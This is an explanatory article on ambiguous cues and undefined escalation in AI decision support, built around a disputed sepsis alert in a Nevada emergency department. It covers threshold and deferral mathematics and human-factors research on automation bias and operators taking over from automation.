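# Ambiguous cues and undefined escalation in AI decision support for hospitals and critical infrastructure

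## What decision support, ambiguous cues and escalation are

Decision support is software that warns, predicts, explains or recommends while a person makes the decision. Hospitals use it to identify patients who are getting worse, and grid operators use it to identify power lines close to overload. Much of it now uses artificial intelligence (AI), and some newer systems act as well as advise. A recurring failure in decision support occurs when the signs fit more than one explanation, nobody has settled who should decide when the system is unsure or a staff member disagrees with it, and acting on the wrong explanation does harm of its own.

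### The dialysis patient

A dispute in a Nevada emergency department shows the pattern on a small scale. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, from February 2026, gives the fullest account. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, was helping out in the department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart listened to the crew's report, a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment is critical. The charge nurse, who supervises the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to get the woman into a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

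Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a tube that connects a patient with failed kidneys to a blood-cleaning machine. He warned that her body might not cope with the usual large dose of fluid, which could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the flag, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

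An Associated Press story from a year earlier, which appears in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), describes the same dispute with a different ending, in which the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. Neither version states whether she had sepsis, which product raised the flag or how she fared. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, dates the event only to "a few years" before publication. The hospital declined to discuss the case and described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. So the published record is essentially Hart's recollection.

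According to that record, the people involved knew different things. The charge nurse knew about the flag and the protocol, and then learned about the catheter from Hart. Hart had the patient in front of him. The physician heard the two of them argue. It is unknown whether the data behind the flag included the patient's kidney failure.

It is also unclear who at St. Rose had the authority to overrule the flag, but federal reporting rules offer a hint. The US government scores hospitals on their sepsis care using a standard dose of 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, more than two litres for an average adult. According to the Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024), a smaller dose counts only if a physician, an advanced practice nurse or a physician assistant orders it and documents a reason. Slides from the Quality Reporting Center (2024) list kidney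 failure and concern about fluid overload among the acceptable reasons. An ordinary bedside nurse may not make the exception. The written rules were once stricter. ICD10monitor's *Important Update* describes a measure that specified the full dose through the end of 2021, and clinicians who worried about its effect on patients with failing hearts or kidneys. Yet the Quality Reporting Center (2015) had already told hospitals that the measure was "not a mandate for care" and that physicians should use their judgement. These rules are not the hospital's own protocol, but they are consistent with an account in which only the physician's word changed the treatment.

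It is less certain than either article implies that the fluids would have hurt her. Yaxley, Lesser and Campbell (2025), in *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, call excess fluid "a constant danger" for these patients. They also report that no prospective study has examined fluid resuscitation in dialysis patients, and that several retrospective studies of those with sepsis found no link between the amount of fluid given and death, length of stay or the need for a breathing tube. Another review, *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, collects similar findings and attributes them to sepsis widening the blood vessels, which makes room for the extra volume. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) only "suggest" the standard dose, on low-certainty evidence, and allow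 for differences between patients. They also prefer norepinephrine to dopamine in septic shock. The protocol might therefore have helped the woman if she had sepsis, but neither Hart nor the charge nurse could know that.

### Ambiguity, noise and novelty

An emergency department is a control setting, a place where people watch something that changes, such as a patient or a power grid, and must act in time to keep it safe. A cue is any sign they base a decision on, such as a reading, an alarm, a symptom or a message. Hart's cues were the ambulance report, the blood pressure, the flag and the catheter.

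A cue is ambiguous when it fits two or more situations that call for different actions. For example, Yaxley and colleagues name sepsis, a failing heart and a heart attack among the possible causes of a severe fall in blood pressure during dialysis, and a large infusion that helps in sepsis can make a failing heart worse. A sepsis alert is ambiguous in the same way, because software computes it from similar signs. Popular Science describes an older rule, the SIRS criteria, under which a patient counts as at risk if two of four signs are abnormal: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. Someone with a broken arm also has a fast pulse and fast breathing, and can set off the alert.

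The catheter left the situation ambiguous. Long-term dialysis makes people more susceptible to infection, so the catheter was, if anything, a reason to take sepsis more seriously, but it was also a reason to fear the treatment. Yaxley and colleagues report that dialysis patients are sent to intensive care mainly for sepsis, the danger the flag indicated, and fluid on the lungs, the danger Hart raised. His finding changed the likely harm from treatment more than it changed the diagnosis.

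Noise is a different problem from ambiguity, since even a perfect reading can be ambiguous. A reading is noisy when the cuff slips or the patient moves, and the number on the screen strays from the true pressure. Better measurement fixes this. For patients in shock whose cuff readings disagree from one attempt to the next, SCCM advises a sensor inside an artery. That would not have helped Hart, because nobody doubted that the woman's pressure was low.

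Novelty is a separate problem from ambiguity and means that a situation is new to the staff or the software. Fortune (2024) describes a sepsis model that follows more than 150 variables per patient. It handles ambiguity by sending no alert when another condition explains the pattern with higher confidence, and it treats a complex case unlike any in its past data differently from an ordinary one. The woman in Henderson was not a novel case, because dialysis patients make up about 5% of intensive care admissions in the United States and Europe, and the people who write a sepsis protocol can expect them.

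### The five elements of an escalation path

Escalation means passing a decision to a person or team with more authority or skill. An escalation path is the rule for doing so, and a complete one fixes five things:

- what triggers the escalation
- who receives it
- what information the recipient gets
- how long the recipient has
- what happens if nobody answers

Escalation is undefined when an organisation has left one or more of these open.

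British hospitals have an example of a defined escalation path in NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020), a competent clinician should assess a patient with a new score of 5 or 6 within 60 minutes, and a patient with a new score of 7 or more within 30 minutes. If the patient with the higher score does not improve, a senior clinician should review the case within a further set time. The table compares this path with what the two press accounts report from Henderson.

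| Element | NEWS2, new score of 7 or more | The dialysis patient |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The score, or any concern about the patient | The flag triggered treatment; no known trigger for a nurse's objection |
| Recipient | A clinician competent in acute illness, whom each hospital designates | The charge nurse, who repeated the order; nobody designated after that |
| Information | The score and its raised components, with the assessor's judgement | Hart reported the catheter and the danger of fluid |
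| Time | Assessment within 30 minutes | No limit for answering the objection, while the fluids were due at once |
| No answer | A local process to ensure that a response always occurs | None known; a physician happened to overhear |

Only the information clearly got through. The hospital may have had a written rule for such disputes, but nobody in the story used one. The decision reached a physician because one was within earshot.

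NEWS2 also has a default for one ambiguous cue. When staff cannot tell whether a patient's confusion is new or normal for that person, they should assume it is new until someone confirms otherwise, and new confusion alone scores enough to require urgent assessment. If the assumption is wrong, a clinician has done an unnecessary assessment. In Henderson, the flag led straight to a treatment, so a wrong assumption could have harmed the patient. SCCM suggests a middle course, again on low-certainty evidence, in which a team meets at the bedside after a positive sepsis screen to discuss diagnosis and treatment. In Henderson, such a meeting might have involved the physician before the treatment was ordered.

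An escalation path also has to be safe for staff to use. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *National Consensus Statement* (2021) calls for charts that show both the threshold for escalation and the response to it, and says that nobody should be criticised for escalating a deteriorating patient's care. According to Scientific American, Hart's objection landed "as defiance". He may not be unusual. In a survey of 2,300 members of the union National Nurses United, 29% said they could not override AI-generated classifications they disagreed with, according to *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024) in the union's magazine. The union campaigns against these systems, and its members may not resemble nurses at large, so the figure is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

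Sometimes the missing element is how quickly staff must respond. In 2023 UC Davis Health, a California hospital system, tested the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that managers had few clear answers when nurses asked how quickly they had to respond. The hospital concluded that the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors and did not adopt the device.

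### Four functions that software can take over

How much an undefined escalation path matters depends partly on how much of the work the software does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In a grid control room, these would be measuring the current in a line, predicting that the line will overload, deciding to cut off some customers, and opening the breaker.

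A warning score such as NEWS2 mainly performs the second function. Nurses or monitors collect the readings, the score combines them into a number, and people do the rest. A recommendation tool also performs the third. It might propose a volume of fluid, which a clinician accepts or rejects. An agent that can act performs all four. Scientific American mentions systems said to adjust a patient's oxygen flow or reorder an emergency department's queue with little human input, and a pilot project in Utah that uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions.

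The Henderson flag ranks lower on this scale than its effect would suggest. According to published accounts, the software only gathered and interpreted data. The action came from the hospital's protocol, and the charge nurse passed it on as an order. A warning can therefore work as a command without any change to the software. The charge nurse's insistence could be explained equally well by automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against other evidence, or by obedience to the protocol. A person still had to hang the bag of fluid and could refuse. If an AI agent carries out the action itself, that check exists only if someone has designed it in.

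### Right and wrong alarms

A false alarm is an alert for a condition that is absent, and a miss is a condition that is present but triggers no alert. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

Nurses describe both kinds of error. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, gave Scientific American an estimate that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Their positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, would then be roughly 50%. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to check every alert. Beebe described misses to Hwang: "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off."

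Sensitivity and specificity don't measure the harm Hart feared. An unintended consequence is harm that a well-meant alert or action causes, as distinct from harm that it fails to prevent. If the woman had had sepsis, a hospital that tracked only these two measures would have recorded the flag as a success, even if she had ended up with fluid in her lungs as an unintended consequence.

### Kinds of evidence

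One nurse's story, with two published endings, can show that such a dispute happens, but not how often, or whether the software made it more likely. Researchers can use mathematical theory to calculate when it is best to act, wait or hand over, but the calculation requires knowing how likely and how bad each outcome is, which ward staff seldom do. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, explains why a person who mostly watches is badly placed to take over. Accident investigators reconstruct a single sequence of events in great detail, but they start from a known disaster and see much less of the days when the same arrangement worked. Experiments with operators and clinicians can isolate a cause, though usually in a simulation. Tests of AI systems can isolate causes in the software's behaviour, using cases whose right answers the testers have fixed beforehand. Trials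 and monitoring of deployed systems record what happened to real patients and power grids, but often not why. Interviews and surveys record what staff experience and fear, and the law determines who is responsible for the outcome, but neither measures how safe a system is.

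## The mathematics of acting, waiting or handing over

### Why most alerts can be wrong

If a warning system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients, 20 of whom (2%) have the illness, it flags 16 of the ill patients and misses 4. It also flags 98 (10%) of the 980 patients without the illness. Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 14%.

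This can happen without any fault in the software. Patients without the illness outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so even with a modest error rate among them, wrong alerts far outnumber right ones. On a ward where 20% of patients were ill, the same system would produce 160 right alerts and 80 wrong ones, a positive predictive value of 67%. Because the predictive value depends so much on the base rate (how common the illness is), a hospital cannot assume that a figure from another hospital, or even from another of its own wards, will hold on a given ward.

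Most such systems compute a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold, which the hospital can change. Suppose a higher threshold lowered sensitivity to 60% and raised specificity to 97%. Staff would then get about 41 alerts, 12 of them correct (29%), and 8 ill patients would go unflagged. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* (Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this trade-off at a large German university hospital, where about 1.2% of patients fell during their stay. When the threshold was a predicted risk of 50%, 81% of alerts were correct, but the model caught only 16% of the patients who fell. When it was 8%, the model caught 67% of them, but only 16% of alerts were correct. Those figures use records from the whole stay. With only the first 24 hours of data, a model using the 8% threshold caught about 10%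 of the patients who fell.

Statistical criteria alone cannot determine the threshold. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, applied several standard methods of choosing a threshold to one deterioration score at a South Korean hospital. Some of the team work for the company that makes the score. Youden's index, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, gave 19.2 alarms per 100 patient-days and a sensitivity of 78%. The F1 score, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value, gave 0.7 alarms and a sensitivity of 19%. The team preferred to fix a tolerable number of alarms first, and chose a threshold that gave 6.4 alarms and a sensitivity of 59%. Warnings came on average 255 minutes before the event with Youden's index, 219 with the team's threshold and 147 with the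 F1 score.

Each method implicitly assumes how bad a missed patient is compared with a false alarm. In the ward of 1,000, catching one more ill patient raises sensitivity by 5 percentage points, and 49 more false alarms lower specificity by 5 points. Youden's index therefore gives one missed patient the same weight as 49 false alarms, whatever the illness and whatever staff do in response. A hospital that disagrees with that weighting should look at how many of the extra alerts are true, rather than at the average for all alerts. On a 24-bed geriatric ward, according to *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, one looser trigger would have caught one more event every ten days and raised about 14 more alarms in that time, 13 of them false.

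### The price of asking and the price of a mistake

Once someone has put a price on errors, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set it out for an AI agent that makes a yes-or-no prediction and then either acts on it or passes the decision to a person. A correct action costs nothing. A wrong action costs c_w. Escalating costs c_l, the person's time and effort, which is less than c_w. If the prediction has a chance p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Escalating is cheaper when

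c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If a mistake is 4 times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. If a mistake is 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in their first theorem that a threshold set this way is the only one that minimises expected loss, as long as the agent's confidence is calibrated.

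DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem covers an agent whose confidence is off by a constant amount. An agent that overstates its chances by 10 points and applies a 95% threshold is in effect applying an 85% threshold, so it acts in cases where it should ask. An agent that understates its chances asks too often. The expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction, and they found both kinds of bias among language models.

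Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence. If a mistake counts as a loss of 20 and a question as a loss of 1, an underconfident agent wastes at most 1 per case by asking a question it did not need to ask. An overconfident agent that acts with only a 50% chance of being right loses 10 on average, when it would have lost 1 by asking.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on pattern recognition. Under Chow's rule, a classifier declines to answer when the probability of its most likely answer is below one minus the penalty for declining, which is the same formula with the penalty for a mistake set to 1. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the general relation between the error rate and the refusal rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) is a forerunner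 of the second theorem. It showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer, which would suit a system that is overconfident about sepsis but not about heart failure.

Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty for declining a case, no matter who takes it over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proved that a fixed penalty is right only when the next decision-maker does equally well on every case. They called the more general problem learning to defer, in which the software learns when to pass a case on by taking into account the other party's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own. Their example is a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule it should pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient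 is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) reduces the choice between acting and handing over to a comparison. If all mistakes are equally serious and asking the expert has no drawback, the software should hand over exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as it is. The expert may see things the software cannot, as Hart saw the catheter, and may therefore judge a case better even when the software is confident. The software has to identify such cases without the expert's information, which is difficult.

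### A person who errs, or does not answer

*Act or Escalate?* scored each prediction against a recorded human decision, so the person is always right by definition. Real recipients make mistakes, and some do not answer the phone. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much these two facts matter.

Suppose a system is 85% confident in a proposed action, a mistake carries a loss of 20, and escalating carries a loss of 1. Acting then has an expected loss of 0.15 × 20 = 3, while escalating to a person who never errs has a loss of 1. If the person errs 5% of the time, the expected loss from escalating rises to 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, which is still better than acting. In general, the system should escalate when its confidence p is below h − c_l/c_w, where h is the person's chance of being right, c_l is the loss from escalating and c_w is the loss from a mistake. The person's 5% error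 rate therefore lowers the threshold from 95% to 90%.

The person's reliability also varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Specificity is only one part of accuracy, but if the overall reliability of the person in the example fell by a similar amount, from 95% to 84%, the expected loss from escalating would be 4.2 and the system should act. Mou and colleagues propose a deferral rule that tracks the person's recent record and shifts cases to the software when that record worsens. In tests on simulated experts, it was more accurate than rules that ignore time.

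The decision to hand over also depends on how many people are waiting for the same expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can send questions to a queue of human reviewers. The system accounts for the delay that each new question causes for later ones, so it asks less readily as the backlog grows. When the queue is full, it has to answer for itself. The paper still assumes that experts never make mistakes and that every question in the queue eventually gets an answer.

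Now suppose that a share q of calls goes unanswered, that nothing happens in those cases, and that doing nothing costs 15. The system pays 1 for every call. It pays a further 1 on average for the person's mistakes when someone answers, and 15 when nobody does. Escalating therefore costs

1 + (1 − q) × 1 + q × 15 = 2 + 14q.

Acting still costs 3, so it becomes the better choice once q passes one in fourteen, or about 7%.

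| Share of calls unanswered | Average cost of escalating | Confidence above which acting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 90% |
| 5% | 2.7 | 86.5% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 83% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 76% |
| 50% | 9.0 | 55% |

If half of all calls go unanswered, a system that is right only slightly more often than it is wrong should act on its own. This is a reason to fix the phone rota, not to trust the system, but a designer who sets a cautious threshold without fixing the rota makes outcomes worse.

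The result depends even more on what happens after an unanswered call. Suppose the system carries out its proposed action when nobody replies, and the delay does no harm. An unanswered call would then carry a loss of 3 instead of 15, and the expected loss from escalating would be 2 + 2q. Escalating would be the better choice as long as fewer than 50% of calls went unanswered, compared with 7% under the original default.

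So nobody can set the threshold properly while the escalation path is undefined. The threshold is the trigger, the first of the path's five elements, and its correct value depends on the other four. Who receives the call and what they learn from it determine how likely they are to be right. The time limit determines how much harm builds up during the wait, and the rule for unanswered calls determines how much harm follows when nobody answers. A designer could estimate the share of unanswered calls, q, and a good estimate of the average would be enough because the expected loss rises linearly with q. But the designer cannot estimate the loss from an unanswered call until the organisation has decided what happens after one. Anyone who ships a system with a threshold anyway has assumed answers to all of these questions, usually without recording them.

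### Waiting for more information

A third option is to wait for another reading or test result. In the running example, suppose a quick test would raise the system's confidence from 85% to 97% four times out of five, and otherwise lower it to 37%. Average confidence stays at 85%, but the test is still valuable because the system can act after a good result, at a cost of 0.6, and escalate after a bad one, at a cost of 2. The average cost is 0.88, compared with 2 for escalating at once, so waiting is worthwhile if the test and the delay together cost less than 1.12.

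Optimal stopping is the mathematics of when to stop gathering evidence and decide. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies it to a small "junior" language model that can hand a task to a stronger "senior" one partway through. The junior model keeps a competence posterior, a running estimate of the chance that its finished answer will be correct. Each new signal multiplies the odds of success by a likelihood ratio, which is the signal's frequency in successful runs divided by its frequency in failed ones. For example, a 60% chance is odds of 3 to 2. A signal that is twice as common in failed runs halves the odds to 3 to 4, a chance of 43%. Developers estimate the ratios from past runs with known outcomes rather than taking the model's raw uncertainty at face value.

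The likelihood ratio also distinguishes noise from ambiguity. A noisy reading has a ratio close to 1, but a slight lean in one direction adds up over many readings. Shaikh proved that the chance of a wrong decision then shrinks exponentially as evidence accumulates. An ambiguous cue that is equally common in both conditions has a ratio of exactly 1, so repeating it doesn't change the odds. Waiting only helps if the next piece of information is more likely in one condition than the other, so an escalation path that allows time for "more data" should specify which data to wait for.

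Shaikh showed that the best policy is always a threshold on the competence posterior, and that this threshold changes over time. At the last step, when there is nothing left to wait for, the threshold is the senior's reliability minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost, which gives 90% in the running example. At earlier steps, continuing adds a further cost, which favours handing over early, but it may also settle the matter, which favours carrying on.

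Shaikh simulated tasks of 40 steps in which the junior succeeded 60% of the time and the senior 90%. When each step took little computing time, the best threshold for handing over stayed between 2% and 8% for nearly the whole run and then jumped to 75% at the end, so the system gave up early only on nearly hopeless cases. A short-sighted rule, which compared handing over now with finishing alone and ignored the chance to reconsider, started with a threshold of about 83%. It handed over 62% of tasks at the first step, used more computing time and got fewer answers right (93.4% against 96.0%). When each step took ten times as much computing time, the best policy was to hand over at once during the first half of the run. A patient who is getting worse by the minute is closer to that case, although delay there harms the patient rather than using computing time.

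All of this assumes that the running estimate is sound. Shaikh's central result limits the damage when it is not. Under the short-sighted rule, the extra loss is at most the loss from a mistake multiplied by the average gap between the system's confidence and the confidence that the evidence justifies. The worst gaps come from confident errors, in which a failing case produces the same signals as a successful one. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system asked for help in 37% of cases instead of 47%. Moving the threshold cannot catch these failures without also handing over the successful cases that look the same.

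A well-calibrated system can still be useless. In the ward of 1,000, a system that gave every patient a 2% risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not show which patients were at higher risk. Shaikh recommends the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, because it penalises both poor calibration and failure to tell cases apart.

Confident errors can also go undetected. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues studied, the correct answer becomes known only when an expert reviews the case. A system that overestimates its accuracy on some type of question stops sending those questions for review, so it never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their remedy is to assume the worst plausible accuracy for each type of question until experts have reviewed enough cases. This takes more expert time at the start, which a hospital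 would have to plan for.

In Shaikh's one trial with real models, on 257 programming tasks, the senior model solved 81% overall but only 54 of the 97 that the junior had failed. Hard cases tend to be hard for everyone, so the formula should use the recipient's reliability on the cases handed over, which may be well below its usual reliability. The trial used a fixed threshold, so only simulations support the advantage of the changing threshold.

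### Actions that cannot be undone

None of these models distinguishes an action that staff can reverse from one they cannot, but the example is easy to extend. The simplest effect of reversibility is to change the penalty for a mistake. If staff can notice and correct a wrong action, reducing its penalty from 20 to 4, the threshold for acting falls from 90% to 70%. If a wrong action is fatal and its penalty is 200, the threshold rises to 94.5%. However large the penalty, the threshold never exceeds 95%, the person's own reliability. When the penalty for a mistake is large enough, the penalty for asking hardly matters, and the rule becomes Mozannar and Sontag's comparison of who is more likely to be right.

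The other effect is on waiting, because an irreversible action destroys the value of any information that arrives later. In the example with the quick test, acting immediately and irreversibly has an expected loss of 3, while waiting for the result has an expected loss of 0.88 plus the harm from the delay. Suppose instead that staff can start the action immediately, run the test and undo the action if the result is bad. A bad result occurs one time in five, so the expected loss is 0.88 plus a fifth of the loss from undoing the action, including any harm done in the meantime. If that loss is 1, acting first is better than waiting if the harm from the delay is more than 0.2.

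This is a reason to look for reversible versions of an action before arguing about thresholds. Staff can stop a slow infusion of fluid after the first few hundred millilitres, but they cannot quickly remove two litres from a patient whose kidneys have failed. In the version of the Henderson story with the slow infusion, the physician may have found such a middle course. A rule that always prefers waiting to acting does not account for the fact that doing nothing can also be irreversible. Untreated sepsis damages organs, and an overloaded power line can fail while the control room waits for a second opinion.

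### Disputed costs and unfamiliar cases

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat the harms and burdens of each choice as known and fixed. In a hospital, people can reasonably disagree about them, partly because they fall on different people. A false alarm takes a nurse's time, a missed case harms a patient, and prompt fluids help a US hospital's sepsis score even where they do the patient no good. The formulas cannot settle such disputes, but they can make them explicit, because every threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed case is relative to an unnecessary alert. With calibrated risks, an alert at 8% makes sense if one missed fall is as bad as 11.5 unnecessary alerts (92 divided by 8), and an alert at 50% makes sense if the two are equally bad. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues argue that a low threshold suits falls because the usual precautions, such as closer monitoring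 and help with going to the toilet, cost little and carry little risk. That argument would not apply to an alert that leads directly to a large infusion.

The formulas also assume that people respond the same way whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold below which the system asks a person leads to more calls, which lengthen queues and tire recipients, and staff respond less to alerts as false ones accumulate. The share of unanswered calls and the recipient's error rate therefore depend partly on the threshold, which was itself calculated from them. A hospital would have to set a threshold, measure both figures again and adjust, because figures from before the system was introduced reflect a different workload.

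The hardest cases are unlike anything in the system's past data. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes declining a case because it is ambiguous from declining it because it is novel. Many common classifiers can decline only ambiguous cases, because they learn the boundary between, say, sepsis and no sepsis, but not which patients are typical. A patient unlike any in the training data can also be far from that boundary. The classifier will then report high confidence, which would lead it to act under every threshold in this section.

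Developers can add a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before the classifier processes it. The filter needs its own threshold, and the cost formula is little help in setting it. The formula starts from the chance that the system is right, and nobody has a record from which to estimate that chance for a case with no precedent.

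## Human factors theory: why taking over from automation is hard

Whether software should hand a case over to a person depends partly on how likely that person is to be right. Human factors research gives reasons to expect that people will be right less often once automation does most of the work, with the largest drop in the rare cases that the automation cannot handle.

### Bainbridge's ironies

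*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but designers also make errors, and they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. The operator must also check that the automation is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it is not.

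Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. A swinging output then becomes an ambiguous cue, because the operator can't easily tell whether the process is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy.

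Taking over also requires knowledge, which people build up by acting and seeing the results, and retain by using it. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Finally, taking over requires a current picture of the process, including predictions and decisions already made. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture, but someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time to do so.

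Monitoring is no easier. Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The task is also odd in principle, because operators must judge the decisions of a computer that the organisation installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

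Supervisors get out of practice too, so escalation can lead to someone with more authority but no more current skill than the person who called. Training helps only in part, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Written procedures cannot cover every situation, so organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to handle the rest. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most spending on training.

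This argument implies that a person who takes over when a cue is ambiguous will be slow to work out which explanation is right, because that takes recent knowledge of the process and a feel for how it responds. Automation can also hide the cue, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The paper draws on a small number of early studies and explains why these problems arise, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

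### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, is best known for her work on situation awareness, which has three levels: perception of what is happening, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what comes next. For example, a nurse perceives that a patient's blood pressure is low, comprehends that the patient may be in shock, and projects what a large infusion would do.

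People are "out of the loop" when a computer controls the process and they only watch or approve its actions. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four consequences, which are that people miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of the state of the system and lose manual skill. Slides from NASA distinguish failing to notice that something is wrong from failing to understand what is wrong. This distinction matters because an alarm can make people notice a problem without helping them understand it.

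Ambiguous cues mostly cause trouble at the level of comprehension. Everyone in Henderson could see that the woman's blood pressure was low, so a louder alarm would not have helped. The theory predicts that someone who has been out of the loop will notice such a cue but take longer to interpret it. Consistent with this, *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports that people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after an automated navigation adviser failed. When a process gets worse by the minute, a correct but slow interpretation can do as much harm as a wrong one.

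### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite errors, misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (neglecting automation that would have helped). Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. A cruise ship's crew let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, and paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mainly to false alarms, often caused by designers ignoring the base rate when they set the alarm threshold. They call it abuse to automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who remain. Abuse is how operators end up with what Bainbridge calls an arbitrary collection of tasks.

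Ambiguous cues can lead staff to rely on a system too little or too much. Staff who have seen many false alarms may dismiss the next alert, even a correct one. If the system has nearly always been right, they may accept its interpretation without checking. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, trace both errors to a single fault. In their invented example, software recommends a landing order that an air traffic controller cannot understand in the time available. The controller might follow it anyway or learn to ignore the software altogether. So the theory predicts that reliance will be poorly matched to the system's accuracy, but often cannot predict whether staff will rely on it too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley say that large differences between individuals make the use of automation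 hard to predict.

Automation bias is a form of misuse that can lead people to act on a wrong prompt (an error of commission) or fail to act because no prompt came (an error of omission). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people do not look at easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. Prompting people to look at the evidence might correct the weak form, which resembles inattention, but it would do little for the strong form.

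The concept fits ambiguous cues imperfectly because it assumes evidence that contradicts the system, whereas an ambiguous cue is compatible with both the system's interpretation and another one. People will most likely adopt the software's interpretation and stop looking for the observation that would settle the matter. If the software has raised no alert, they will most likely adopt the harmless interpretation. People can also be right to trust an alert but wrong to take the action attached to it. In Henderson, the catheter cast doubt on the treatment rather than on the flag, so the charge nurse's insistence only resembles the strong form.

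### Automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, studied airline crews through interviews, surveys, incident reports and simulator sessions. They found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without being instructed to immediately beforehand, users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays. For example, they might notice that the aircraft had flown through the altitude at which they expected it to level off. By then they could have little time to recover.

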